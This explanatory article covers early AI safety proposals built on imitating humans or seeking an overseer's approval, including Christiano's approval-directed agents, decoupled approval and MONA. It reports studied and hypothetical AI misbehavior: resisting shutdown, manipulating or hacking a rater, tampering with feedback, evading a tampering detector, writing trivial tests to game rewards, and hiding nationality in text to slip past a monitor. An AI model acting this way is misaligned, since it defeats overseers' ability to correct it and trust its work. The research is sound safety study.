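# Early proposals to make advanced AI safe by imitating human behavior

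## Why copying a person looked safer than giving a machine a goal

In machine learning, imitation means training a system to reproduce what a person does. From 2014 on, several researchers who worried about the long-run dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) proposed building advanced AI this way. Such a system would do what a particular person would do, or what that person would approve of, rather than pursue a goal of its own. The researchers hoped that in learning to behave like a person, the system would also acquire whatever keeps ordinary people from doing terrible things.

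### The trouble with goals

The proposals responded to a worry about goal-directed agents, which choose actions for their predicted effect on an outcome that their designers have chosen. A chess program is a harmless example. It picks the move that it predicts will give it the best chance of winning. The worry concerns systems that plan well, act in the open world and have a slightly wrong goal. *The Value Learning Problem*, by Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, traces this worry to the fact that a superintelligent machine will do what it is programmed to do, which may fit badly with what its programmers meant.

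The research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical team that uses an advanced system to plan the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might welcome a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies, but be appalled by a plan to spread robotic laboratories that run experiments very fast and damage the biosphere, even though both plans serve the goal as written. An instruction to avoid anything drastic would help if someone could define "drastic" formally, but Taylor and colleagues reported that naive attempts usually reward unintended behavior.

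A harmless goal can lead a machine to take extreme action. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, describes a robot whose only goal is that there be a sandwich in the room. If the robot walks over and makes one, it succeeds with probability 99.9%. Part of the remaining 0.1% is the chance that a person steps in and switches it off. A plan that first makes such interference unlikely might raise the probability of success to 99.9999%, which cuts the risk of failure by a factor of a thousand. An agent that ranks plans only by the probability of a sandwich would prefer this second plan, which a person making lunch would never consider.

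A gap in a machine's goal becomes a bigger problem as the machine becomes more capable, because a better planner finds more of the plans in which the gap matters. Taylor and colleagues compared this to a game-playing program that discovers a glitch worth many points and stops playing the game its programmers cared about. They also pointed out that programmers who notice a flawed goal will want to fix it, so a system that can represent this fact would do better by its current goal if the flaw stayed hidden. At the time, most of this was argument rather than observation. They could cite a fairly weak learning program to support the point about glitches, and a simple formal model to support the point about hidden flaws.

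### What a copy seemed to avoid

Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked at OpenAI by 2017, considered an agent he called a copycat, which predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. A person has hands and eyes where the machine has motors and sensors, so in *Against mimicry* Christiano imagined the user operating the machine by remote control, which gives her outputs the same format as the machine's. The copycat seemed safe because it "never does anything you wouldn't do," so it would not try to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano found this way of ruling out catastrophe unusually simple and easy to understand, but he argued in the same post that the guarantee fails when the machine cannot match the human's performance.

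Imitation also looked safer because it left the planning to the human. Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a variant in which one AI system performs a task alongside a human while another tries to tell their outputs apart. Neither system aims at any result in the outside world, so the only search for a good result takes place in the human's own decisions. A robot whose goal is to make a sandwich can improve its chance of success by keeping people away from its off switch, but doing so would not help a system scored on how much it looks like a person making lunch.

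*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, makes the argument most bluntly. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation in both respects, and easy to detect as one. The argument depends on the premise, which the paper states openly, that an advanced imitator will copy people well. It also covers only extinction. People lie, steal and start wars, and a good imitation of a person who does these things would do them too.

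Imitation also had a practical attraction, because much of machine learning already relied on it under other names, as Christiano (2016) observed in *How common is imitation?*. Systems that recognize objects copy human labelers, and translation systems copy human translators. The main exceptions he saw were game-playing programs and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward. He thought imitation might stop working as systems grew more capable, and that developers would then replace it or add something to it, but he did not expect it to become dangerous. Ceasing to work is a mild failure, but it leaves open what the replacement would be.

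### How a machine learns to copy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything seen so far. The demonstrator is the human whose actions the system learns to copy, and the imitator is the learned policy, meant to act as the demonstrator would. Both are described with probabilities because people do not always do the same thing in the same circumstances. If the demonstrator takes the stairs two days in five, a good imitator should take them about as often.

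The simplest way to build an imitator is behavioral cloning, which applies supervised learning to recorded human actions. Supervised learning fits a model to examples that come with the right answer. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure. An engineer collects demonstrations, perhaps from a human operator's logs, then chooses a type of model and a loss function, which measures how poorly the model's actions match the recorded ones. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small. When the model assigns probabilities to actions, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the action the human took, according to *Physical AI* (2026). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) credits behavioral cloning to Pomerleau in 1988.

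A learner can also keep several candidate models of the demonstrator and weight them by how well they predict the human's actions. After each action, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The resulting weights are the Bayesian posterior. Suppose one model gives a driver a 0.9 probability of braking at an amber light, another gives 0.3, and both start with equal weight. After the driver brakes once, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25; after she brakes twice, they are 0.9 and 0.1. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) bases its imitator on such a posterior. The imitator updates the weights only on actions the demonstrator chose, so its own guesses never count as evidence about the demonstrator.

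To measure how far the imitator is from the demonstrator, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over actions a, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)],

in units called nats. It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and in general its value changes when P and Q trade places. Take a plant operator who pulls the emergency lever with probability 0.001 at each step, and an imitator who pulls it with probability 0.1. With the imitator as P, the sum is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999), or about 0.37 nats. With the human as P, it is 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.1) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9), or about 0.10.

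If the human never pulls the lever, the divergence is infinite with the imitator as P but still only about 0.11 nats with the human as P. Behavioral cloning, given plenty of data, in effect minimizes the divergence with the human as P, which can stay small even if the imitator occasionally does something the human never would. Cohen and colleagues instead proved a bound on the divergence with the imitator as P, which heavily penalizes such actions.

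A small error on the recorded data can also grow once the imitator acts by itself, because its actions affect what it sees next, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a mistake about one picture does not change the next. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of automated driving, describes how small mistakes typically carry the car away from the states the expert visited, after which the predictions can get worse quickly. A careful human driver seldom drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings hold few examples of how to steer back. The model has to guess, and a bad guess takes the car further off, where there are even fewer examples. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this by its standard name, covariate shift. In a standard analysis that Cohen and colleagues review, the bound on total error grows with the square of the length of the task.

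One difficulty for the safety argument is that the claim "it will do only what the human would do" is easiest to check in familiar situations, where a catastrophe is least likely. If the human has never faced a situation, there is no recording of their behavior to compare with the machine's.

### The proposals, and what the 2016 agenda asked for

Christiano began in December 2014 with approval-directed agents, which take the action a human overseer would rate highest after long consideration. His posts on imitation followed in about 2015 and 2016, and MIRI's 2016 agenda listed "robust human imitation" as one of its eight research topics. Christiano also proposed meta-execution, in which many copies of an agent each answer a small question to reach one decision together. In 2021 Cohen, Hutter and Nanda released a preprint, published in 2022, on an imitator that asks the demonstrator to choose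 when its models make different predictions about her. Cohen and Hutter's general defense of imitation appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2025.

The idea became a stated research problem in the 2016 agenda. Taylor and colleagues came to it from another of their eight topics, how to design systems that stop and consult a human when the training data do not settle what to do. They asked what would happen if consulting the human were the whole objective, so that the system aimed to do what a trusted human would have done, given time to think. They argued that if a system optimized this objective correctly, the result would be no worse than if the trusted human had the AI's capabilities. This assurance is weaker than it may sound, because it depends on what that person would do with those capabilities.

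Specifying the objective turned out to be hard, because a system told to find out what the human would have done might do best by operating on her brain. Taylor and colleagues therefore wanted a measurable objective on which a system scores better exactly when it imitates the human better, with no reward for interventions of that kind. They proposed looking for one in a simple setting, where a system receives questions in ordinary language, along with a large collection of earlier questions and one particular person's answers. It must answer each new question as that person would. The problem was how to train the system with a statistical guarantee that it would eventually give good answers reliably. Throughout the agenda, they sought demanding guarantees, such as that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period, and methods that would still work on systems far more capable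 than those of 2016.

Taylor and colleagues considered two ways to train a system to answer questions as a human would, and saw a weakness in each. One was to train it against a second system that tries to distinguish its answers from the human's. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, the first learns only to be grammatical. In its talk on the agenda, MIRI added that an imitator cleverer than its judge could put very non-human features in a picture that are too subtle for the judge to notice. The other method was the variational autoencoder, a type of model that learns to generate data like its training data. It can efficiently imitate a human only by using "reversible" algorithms, a limit Taylor and colleagues considered fairly strict.

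They were also unsure that imitation would work for the hard tasks people want advanced AI to do. To copy an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engine design. As far as they knew, nobody had yet worked out which human-imitation tasks allow any guarantee.

### Four things a copy might inherit

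When people call a copy of a human safe, they can have at least four different properties in mind.

A system that faithfully imitates its human operator takes no action that the operator would not take. It copies the operator's faults as well as their virtues, so if the operator is careless, the system will be too.

Instead of copying a person, a system might do only what she would approve of. This allows actions she could never have thought of, such as a strong chess move whose point she sees once someone shows it to her. It also rules out some things she does in anger and would later condemn. But it relies on her judgment of actions she may not fully understand.

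The claim that a system shares the human's values is much stronger than the claim that it matches her behavior. A system that pursued what she values could perhaps be trusted in situations where nobody has watched her act. But matching her behavior is weak evidence that a system shares her values. Taylor and colleagues found it hard to see how anyone could be confident that a system had learned people's true goals rather than similar ones that differ in some undiscovered case. And a very capable system with exactly her values might do many things that she never would.

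Finally, a system might keep unlikely events unlikely, which Cohen and colleagues set out to prove about theirs. If an event would have been improbable with the demonstrator acting the whole time, they bound its probability when the imitator acts instead. Nobody has to say in advance which events are dangerous or what the human values. The copycat's property, by contrast, would allow an imitator of the plant operator to pull the emergency lever at one step in ten, because she does sometimes pull it. Over a hundred steps, the chance of at least one shutdown would rise from about 10% with the operator to nearly 100% with the imitator. A bound of this kind can exclude that result, but it doesn't protect against harm that the human herself would probably have done.

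## Agents that choose the action their overseer would approve

### The rule, and one chess move

Christiano explained approval-directed agents using Hugh, a human overseer, and Arthur, a machine. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything at the time, because Arthur acts on a prediction of his ratings.

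Suppose Arthur is playing chess and has worked out that giving up its queen forces a win in twenty moves. A program whose goal is to win would give up the queen. Arthur instead considers how Hugh would rate the sacrifice after studying the board for an hour. If Hugh would then see the win, Arthur gives up the queen, even if Hugh would never have found the move himself. If Hugh would still see only a lost queen, Arthur plays whichever other move Hugh would rate highest. In Christiano's account, whichever of the two is less able limits the quality of Arthur's decisions, because a move has to look good to both.

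Hugh's ratings still depend on consequences. Christiano wanted Hugh to rate one action above another when he expects it to turn out better, so Hugh does the planning when he judges actions. Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives a needless detour 0.999 and reserves 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the detour has an expected rating of about 0.999, compared with 0.99 for driving across, so Arthur takes the detour.

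In *Abstract approval-direction*, published on the explanatory website Arbital, Christiano argued for rating actions rather than outcomes because a person would need an extreme amount of reflection to judge a whole future, which might span billions of years. To judge an action well enough to guide Arthur, Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence. Christiano also preferred a few hours of ordinary thought to a very long deliberation, because thinking for long enough might change what Hugh cares about.

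### Three kinds of act-based agent

In a post on Arbital, Christiano grouped this design with two others as "act-based agents". All three rely on the user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what she wants done next as a means to something else. But each predicts something different about her.

- An approval-directed agent predicts how she would rate each possible reply, and sends the one she would rate highest.
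- An imitation learner predicts which reply she would tell it to send. The copycat agent is a close relative.
- A narrow value learner predicts what she wants from this exchange, perhaps a satisfied customer and a small refund, and sends the reply that serves those wishes best.

The value learner is "narrow" because it doesn't try to work out what she wants from life. It is hard to say where "narrow" ends. A chess player's preferences might range from liking the look of castling, through wanting to keep a bishop, to win and to have people respect her research team, up to wanting a fulfilling life. Preferences about the individual steps of thought that produce a move are narrower still. Christiano admitted that he didn't know which difference along this scale was important, or at what point errors stop being harmless.

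### Why a rough model of a person might be enough

The safety argument for all three designs starts from the claim that a machine needs to know very little about people to avoid the worst actions. Even a machine with the vaguest understanding of humans could tell that the user wouldn't approve of being killed, wouldn't do the killing herself and wouldn't want it done. Christiano pictured the correct interpretation of her preferences as a point inside a large crater of "good enough" ones. A machine that starts anywhere in the crater will do things like ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating her, and its behavior will improve from there.

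On this view, goals offer no such margin for error, because a machine has a reason to protect even a flawed goal. An approval-directed agent firmly told to switch off might believe it could serve its users better by staying on, but it will switch off if it expects them to rate switching off higher. The overseer's mistakes should also do less damage. If the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates proposals carelessly, Christiano expected the agent, Arthur, to work carelessly and Hugh to notice.

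Christiano reported on Arbital that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, had raised an objection. A machine that studies people might conclude that they take, and approve of, whatever maximizes expected utility, a numerical score of how good the results are on average. If the machine's version of that score differed from what people really value, it could predict that they would approve of an action that kills them. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human, so what mattered was how hard it would be for the machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain, which he thought would be fairly easy.

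The reply is persuasive about the obvious case of killing people, because almost any record of human behavior contains evidence that people object to it. It is less persuasive about actions whose harm is hard to see, since a bad prediction about them doesn't look absurd.

### No more foresight than the user

All three designs have only as much foresight as the user, which Christiano acknowledged was a fundamental drawback. He thought this was in some sense why they were robust, because the machine doesn't take actions whose benefits people can't understand. But it also means that a foolish user's machine will act foolishly, and that users have to be roughly the intellectual equals of the systems they direct.

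Christiano thought people might be able to evaluate a machine's decisions. A user could spend a few days evaluating a decision that the machine made in a few seconds, or leave the evaluation to someone she trusts, such as an engineer at a technology company. She could also get help from other act-based agents, which is the starting point for bootstrapping. Christiano meant human involvement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, by which time he expected people to have replaced all contemporary thinking about AI.

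### Would the agent manipulate its rater?

A machine that chooses actions by their expected ratings might pursue the ratings themselves. A reader raised this concern about a version in which Arthur learns Hugh's approval from examples. At each step Arthur takes the action it expects Hugh to rate highest, and Hugh can later rate any action at any past step. The reader compared Arthur to a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to collect as much reward as possible, limited to planning one step ahead. The reader asked whether Arthur would exploit a flaw in human psychology that produced maximum approval if it found one.

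Christiano's answer depends on Hugh also rating actions Arthur didn't take. An action can affect its own rating in two ways, because choosing it determines which action Hugh's rating applies to, and carrying it out may change Hugh. AIXI counts both effects, while Arthur counts only the first. In Christiano's example, action X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 above X. If Hugh would otherwise rate X 0.5 and Y 0.6, he would rate them 0.7 and 0.8 after X. A reward-seeker chooses X because it would get 0.7 for X and only 0.6 for Y. Arthur compares both actions as rated by the same Hugh, and chooses Y because Hugh rates it 0.1 higher whether or not X has changed him.

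This works because X doesn't change Hugh's ranking. An action that reverses the ranking is more troublesome. Suppose Arthur can either do nothing or hack Hugh's mind, and let p be Arthur's estimate of the probability that it will hack him. An unhacked Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0.9 and hacking at 0, while a hacked Hugh would rate them at 0 and 1. The expected rating of doing nothing is then 0.9 × (1 − p), and that of hacking is p, so Arthur hacks Hugh if p is above about 47% and does nothing if it is below. Either choice is consistent with the estimate that led to it, so Arthur's belief that it will hack Hugh can cause it to do so.

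A one-step AIXI compares 0.9 with 1 and always hacks, so Christiano was right that Arthur is different. But he admitted he didn't know which belief Arthur would settle on, and thought lower-level parts of the machine would determine it. He relied more on two other protections. Designers could make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control, and Hugh could rate an action as he would if it had not happened.

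In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, published on Arbital, Christiano described an approval-directed agent that a programmer could write with existing methods. A learner, A, proposes an action, and the system usually carries it out. Occasionally the system first shows the proposal to a second learner, B, which may challenge it. If B does, a human operator examines the proposal with the help of further approval-directed agents. She gives A +1 or −1 for the quality of the proposal, and B +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate. The system then drops the proposal and asks A for another.

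Since the system never carries out a proposal that the operator has scored, A can't gain from that action's effects on her, but it can still gain from the effects of her reading about it. Christiano acknowledged in his abstract version on Arbital that training would favor actions for which "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", and that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker. He hoped that B and the operator's assistants would expose a deceptive proposal. They would be no help if A could threaten her, or break into her computer and register approval before B could object.

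An earlier version of Christiano's design passed the learners' messages through a slightly less intelligent filter before the operator saw them. He dropped this safeguard when he realized the learners might use the messages to communicate with the filter, and he remarked that this might be a bad omen. He left open how well the design would resist manipulation by systems much more intelligent than their users.

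### Whether this is still maximization

In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a page of notes on these disputes, Rice records a suspicion that an agent that maximizes its overseer's approval is still goal-directed. Its goal would be the rating, and the familiar dangers would follow.

Ryan Carey, commenting on Arbital, argued that the danger comes from choosing the top-rated action. He accepted that if a machine samples from the things people ordinarily do, actions near the good ones may well be good too, but this doesn't protect a machine that searches for the maximum. Suppose Arthur's model of Hugh is accurate except for one action in a million, which it rates far too highly. A machine that samples at random will pick such an action about once in a million steps. A machine that scores ten million candidates and takes the best will have about ten such actions among them, and will almost always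 choose one. The crater argument shows that most errors are harmless, but maximizing makes the harmful ones much more likely to be chosen.

Christiano's most ambitious answer was to apply the rule to Arthur's internal calculations as well. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would not approve of a search for mistakes in his own ratings, so Arthur would be unlikely to find the actions that Hugh wrongly rates highly, since it wouldn't be looking for them. The rule can't govern every step, because predicting Hugh's opinion takes millions of tiny operations that nobody has time to judge. Arthur would carry those out just by following its program, as a goal-directed machine does.

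Nobody had shown how to train such a machine. Common training methods adjust a system's internal workings to improve its output, so they reward reasoning that leads to highly rated output, whether or not Hugh would approve of the reasoning itself. Christiano raised this difficulty himself on Arbital and treated it as an open research question. In discussing the original proposal, he said his largest concern was whether many small steps that Hugh approved of would add up to behavior that Hugh approved of overall.

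His more modest answer was that Arthur searches over single actions, so a long scheme to brainwash Hugh can go ahead only if Hugh would approve of each step. This gives less protection when the actions are larger. Moving a finger leaves little room for a scheme, but Rice noted that Christiano sometimes treated something as broad as "help me stay in control" as one action.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more generally about how much to leave to learning. In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano considered an order to paint all the cars pink. An act-based agent would treat the order as evidence about which steps the user would approve of, and would have to learn that she objects to plans with huge side effects. He wanted to turn almost every such problem into a learning problem, then find out by experiment which ones were hard. He pointed out that hand-coded solutions had tended to do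 worse than learned ones, and that future researchers would have better learning systems.

Yudkowsky worried that experiments might not settle the matter before it became critical. If simple systems went wrong, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix them, and Yudkowsky was not sure the world would last until then. Yudkowsky, in turn, could dismiss good results from simple systems because the tests used the same kinds of problems as the training. He was willing for people to try both approaches in parallel. His second scenario is a reason for caution about the experiments that followed, which mostly went well but used small, artificial worlds.

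### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned Christiano's point about unchosen actions into a training method. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives feedback on the action it has taken, so if an action raises its score by corrupting the feedback, training makes that action more likely. Under decoupled approval, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then uses the answer to adjust the probability of the action the supervisor evaluated.

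The DeepMind team proved that this removes the incentive to tamper under a strong assumption. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of action k in situation s, and let c be the amount by which tampering inflates the reported score. The learner sees δ(s, k) + c. The proof requires c to be the same whichever action the learner asks about, as in Christiano's example, where every rating rises by 0.2. In the simplest form of the method, training adjusts the policy in proportion to

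(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s),

where π(k | s) is the probability of k under the policy and ∇ gives the direction of change that makes k more likely. Since the learner drew k independently of the action that caused the tampering, the part of the adjustment due to c averages out to zero. On average, the policy changes as it would if nobody had tampered.

The assumption excludes what Uesato and colleagues called self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for questions about those same actions. One example is a hack that makes Hugh approve of hacking. The theorem therefore covers Christiano's easy case but not his hard one. Uesato and colleagues considered the assumption too strong for many real settings but suspected that the method would often work without it.

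Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. The door opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change the recorded feedback by pushing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and recorded feedback ever differed by more than 10.

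| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows show results for policy-gradient learners, which apply the adjustment above. With Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

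Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The approval learners optimized only the rating of the present action, so they had no incentive to seek out the blocks, but they did tamper when their route to the apples passed close by. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The tampering detector had reliably caught the earlier agent, but an agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. This agent tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

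The approval in these trials came from a neural network, not a human. The network had already learned the task from the true rewards, so it predicted outcomes very well and had no human psychology to exploit. Each result is also an average of only two training runs, although these differed little for the approval learners. The experiment is good evidence that decoupling removes one incentive, but it does not show how a person would respond to a persuasive proposal.

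### Approval in place of long-range planning

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took the idea to language models. They described Christiano's 2014 proposal as a similar conceptual target, which they had now made formal enough for experiments. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses an action for the sum of all the rewards that follow. A MONA learner in situation s chooses the action a that maximizes

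r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The learner can carry out long plans, but only through steps that look promising to the overseer.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a learner earns a high reward in an unwanted way by combining steps that would not succeed on their own. In the first of three experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards but did not let the reward for the program influence the writing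 of the tests. Its models earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. This pattern held on average over ten training runs with each method.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It praised the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, for whom the correct answer was approval. It warned of "very little disposable income" for an English applicant with identical figures, for whom the correct answer was rejection. The monitor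 almost never penalized this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

The third was a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates, agents needed to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, there was a planning distance at which agents performed well without blocking the camera.

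This approach works only if overseers keep results out of their approval. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in an experiment with loans. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then used the result as the approval for that summary. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. An overseer who relied on a prediction market could unknowingly recreate the problem, because traders might spot the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. Christiano's "approve" therefore has to mean that a step looks sensible in advance, because rewarding whatever turned out well is ordinary reinforcement learning.

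Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA learner has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the approval it receives now, so it can still gain by convincing a human rater that a bad action is good. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take one step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that contains the expected answers. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge, as Christiano advised for Arthur's actions. Even then, a learner can find a longer hack by chance if its first steps happen to earn approval. Farquhar and colleagues thought this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

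The experiments did not remove the foresight limit. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a match that included a move top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues thought a MONA learner would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because the people who would have had to approve it did not foresee its value. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose misbehavior they expected developers to detect and correct.

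The limit is still looser than the one on an imitator. Farquhar and colleagues considered an expert who follows a fixed policy, and an approval signal equal to the reward the expert would earn after each action. A perfect imitator does as well as the expert, while a perfect MONA learner does at least as well from every situation, because it picks the best next step assuming the expert will take over afterwards. If a chess expert would win 60% of games from some position after her own next move, but 65% after a different one, the imitator plays her move and the MONA learner plays the better one.

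## Copying when the machine cannot do what the human does

The comparison with a perfect imitator probably makes imitation look better than it would be in practice. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano argued that a machine may outperform people in many respects but fall short of them in others, and that most realistic systems will be unable to copy a person exactly in any rich domain. This is a problem for his copycat agent, which was supposed never to do anything its user wouldn't. If the agent can't do what the user would do, it has to do something else, and the instruction to copy her doesn't specify what.

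Christiano thought several other objections were easier to answer. The user may notice things that the machine's sensors miss, but the machine can still predict her actions from what it does sense. If she brakes when she hears a siren and the machine has no microphone, it will learn that she sometimes brakes for no reason it can detect, and will do the same. She may also be bad at the task. For example, ordinary control software already moves robots in ways that a person at the controls couldn't. Christiano's answer was to copy a person who has help from other AI systems. Finally, predicting a person can seem a roundabout way to solve the problem she is working on, but a predictor can use any method that helps, so a program that predicts which plan she will follow may itself contain a planning algorithm.

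### Stacking blocks

In Christiano's main example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of her trials she stacks them in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as she does. Anyone who wants the blocks stacked would choose the slow stack. But she never stacks slowly, so a training score that rewards resemblance to her behavior may favor a robot that fails every time.

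Christiano claimed that constant failure is the best imitation under many natural definitions of "best". It makes the robot most likely to do what the human does, minimizes the KL divergence between them, and makes them hardest to tell apart. One can check this by comparing a robot that always fails with one that stacks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in 5%.

| Measure | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% |
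|---|---|---|
| Chance that human and robot do the same thing in separate trials | 5% | 0.25% |
| KL divergence with the robot as P | 3.0 nats | infinite |
| KL divergence with the human as P | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.593 nats | 0.658 nats |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the robot as P, the divergence for constant failure has a single term, 1 × ln(1/0.05), which is about 3.0. In 95% of trials, the slow robot does something the human has zero probability of doing, so its divergence is infinite.

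With the human as P, both divergences are infinite, because she usually stacks fast and neither robot ever does. Behavioral cloning in effect minimizes this divergence, which, taken literally, can't rank the two robots. In practice, models seldom give an outcome a probability of exactly zero. If both robots have the same tiny chance of a fast stack, the divergences become finite and the failing robot has the lower one, by 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15 nats. This is because collapses are the only part of her behavior that either robot reproduces, and the failing robot is more likely to produce them.

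The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from the human's distribution and the robot's distribution to an even mixture of the two, and it is always finite. For the failing robot, the mixture contains 47.5% fast stacks and 52.5% collapses, which gives (0.541 + 0.644)/2, or 0.593. The slow robot and the human overlap only in the 5% of trials that collapse, which gives 0.95 × ln 2, or 0.658, so the failing robot is again closer to the human.

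Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. It is 0.95 for both robots. An ideal judge who watches one trial, equally likely to come from the human or the robot, would correctly identify which it came from 97.5% of the time with either robot. Christiano's claim about telling them apart therefore depends on how the judge is scored. Counting correct guesses produces a tie, while a logarithmic score, which also considers the judge's confidence, favors the failing robot.

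None of these measures ranks the slow robot above the failing one, because they all treat a slow stack and a collapse as equally different from a fast stack. A measure that includes distances between outcomes can. Suppose a slow stack is 1 unit away from a fast stack and a collapse is 10 units away. The distance between the robot's behavior and the human's is then 0.95 × 1 for the slow robot and 0.95 × 10 for the failing one. But somebody has to choose the 1 and the 10, which means telling the machine what matters about stacking blocks. This is easy enough for blocks but much harder for written answers to difficult questions.

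Christiano concluded that an imitator isn't guaranteed to do only what its user would do, and that people shouldn't want that guarantee, because when the machine can't do what the human does, the right behavior is something the human never does. The machine's behavior then depends on how it approximates an objective it can't meet. He considered a return to maximization a sensible response, and the only one that researchers really understood. A machine could infer a goal from the human's behavior and pursue it, or it could maximize a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior. Both options bring back a search for high scores, so he still thought it was worth trying to repair direct imitation.

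### Whether a better learner would solve the problem

Michael Cohen, who later wrote a general defense of imitation with Hutter, didn't see why good sequence prediction would fail here. A nearly ideal predictor would keep updating its models of the human as it saw more of her actions. Cohen accepted that a predictor could go wrong as the robot does if it had too few examples or approximated the ideal badly. Otherwise, he expected it to learn every human skill it is capable of learning. He regarded the complaint that people really want the blocks stacked as just a wish for safe, generally capable AI. He agreed that a more capable option than imitation would be better if someone could show that it was safe.

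This reply works well if the robot's limitation is physical. Christiano himself had suggested that the user operate the machine by remote control. If she has to use the robot's slow arm, she will also take ten seconds, and the robot will have examples of slow stacking to copy. The difficulty remains if the limitation is in learning. A model may be too small, be trained on too few examples, or reach only a mediocre solution during training. Such a model might learn to reproduce her failures long before it can reproduce her successes.

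Christiano later explained that he had mostly been thinking of machines that copy a person who has help from AI assistants. As the assistants improve, that person will eventually do things that a model of fixed size can't reproduce. Cohen's reply is weaker here because it applies only to what the imitator can learn.

In the discussion that followed, a critic argued that imitation would also require a lot of resources. An imitator has to reproduce details that may be irrelevant to the task, such as a person's characteristic mistakes or a memory triggered by a picture. A goal-directed system can ignore these details and model people only as closely as its goal requires. People might therefore build dangerous goal-directed systems before they could build accurate imitators.

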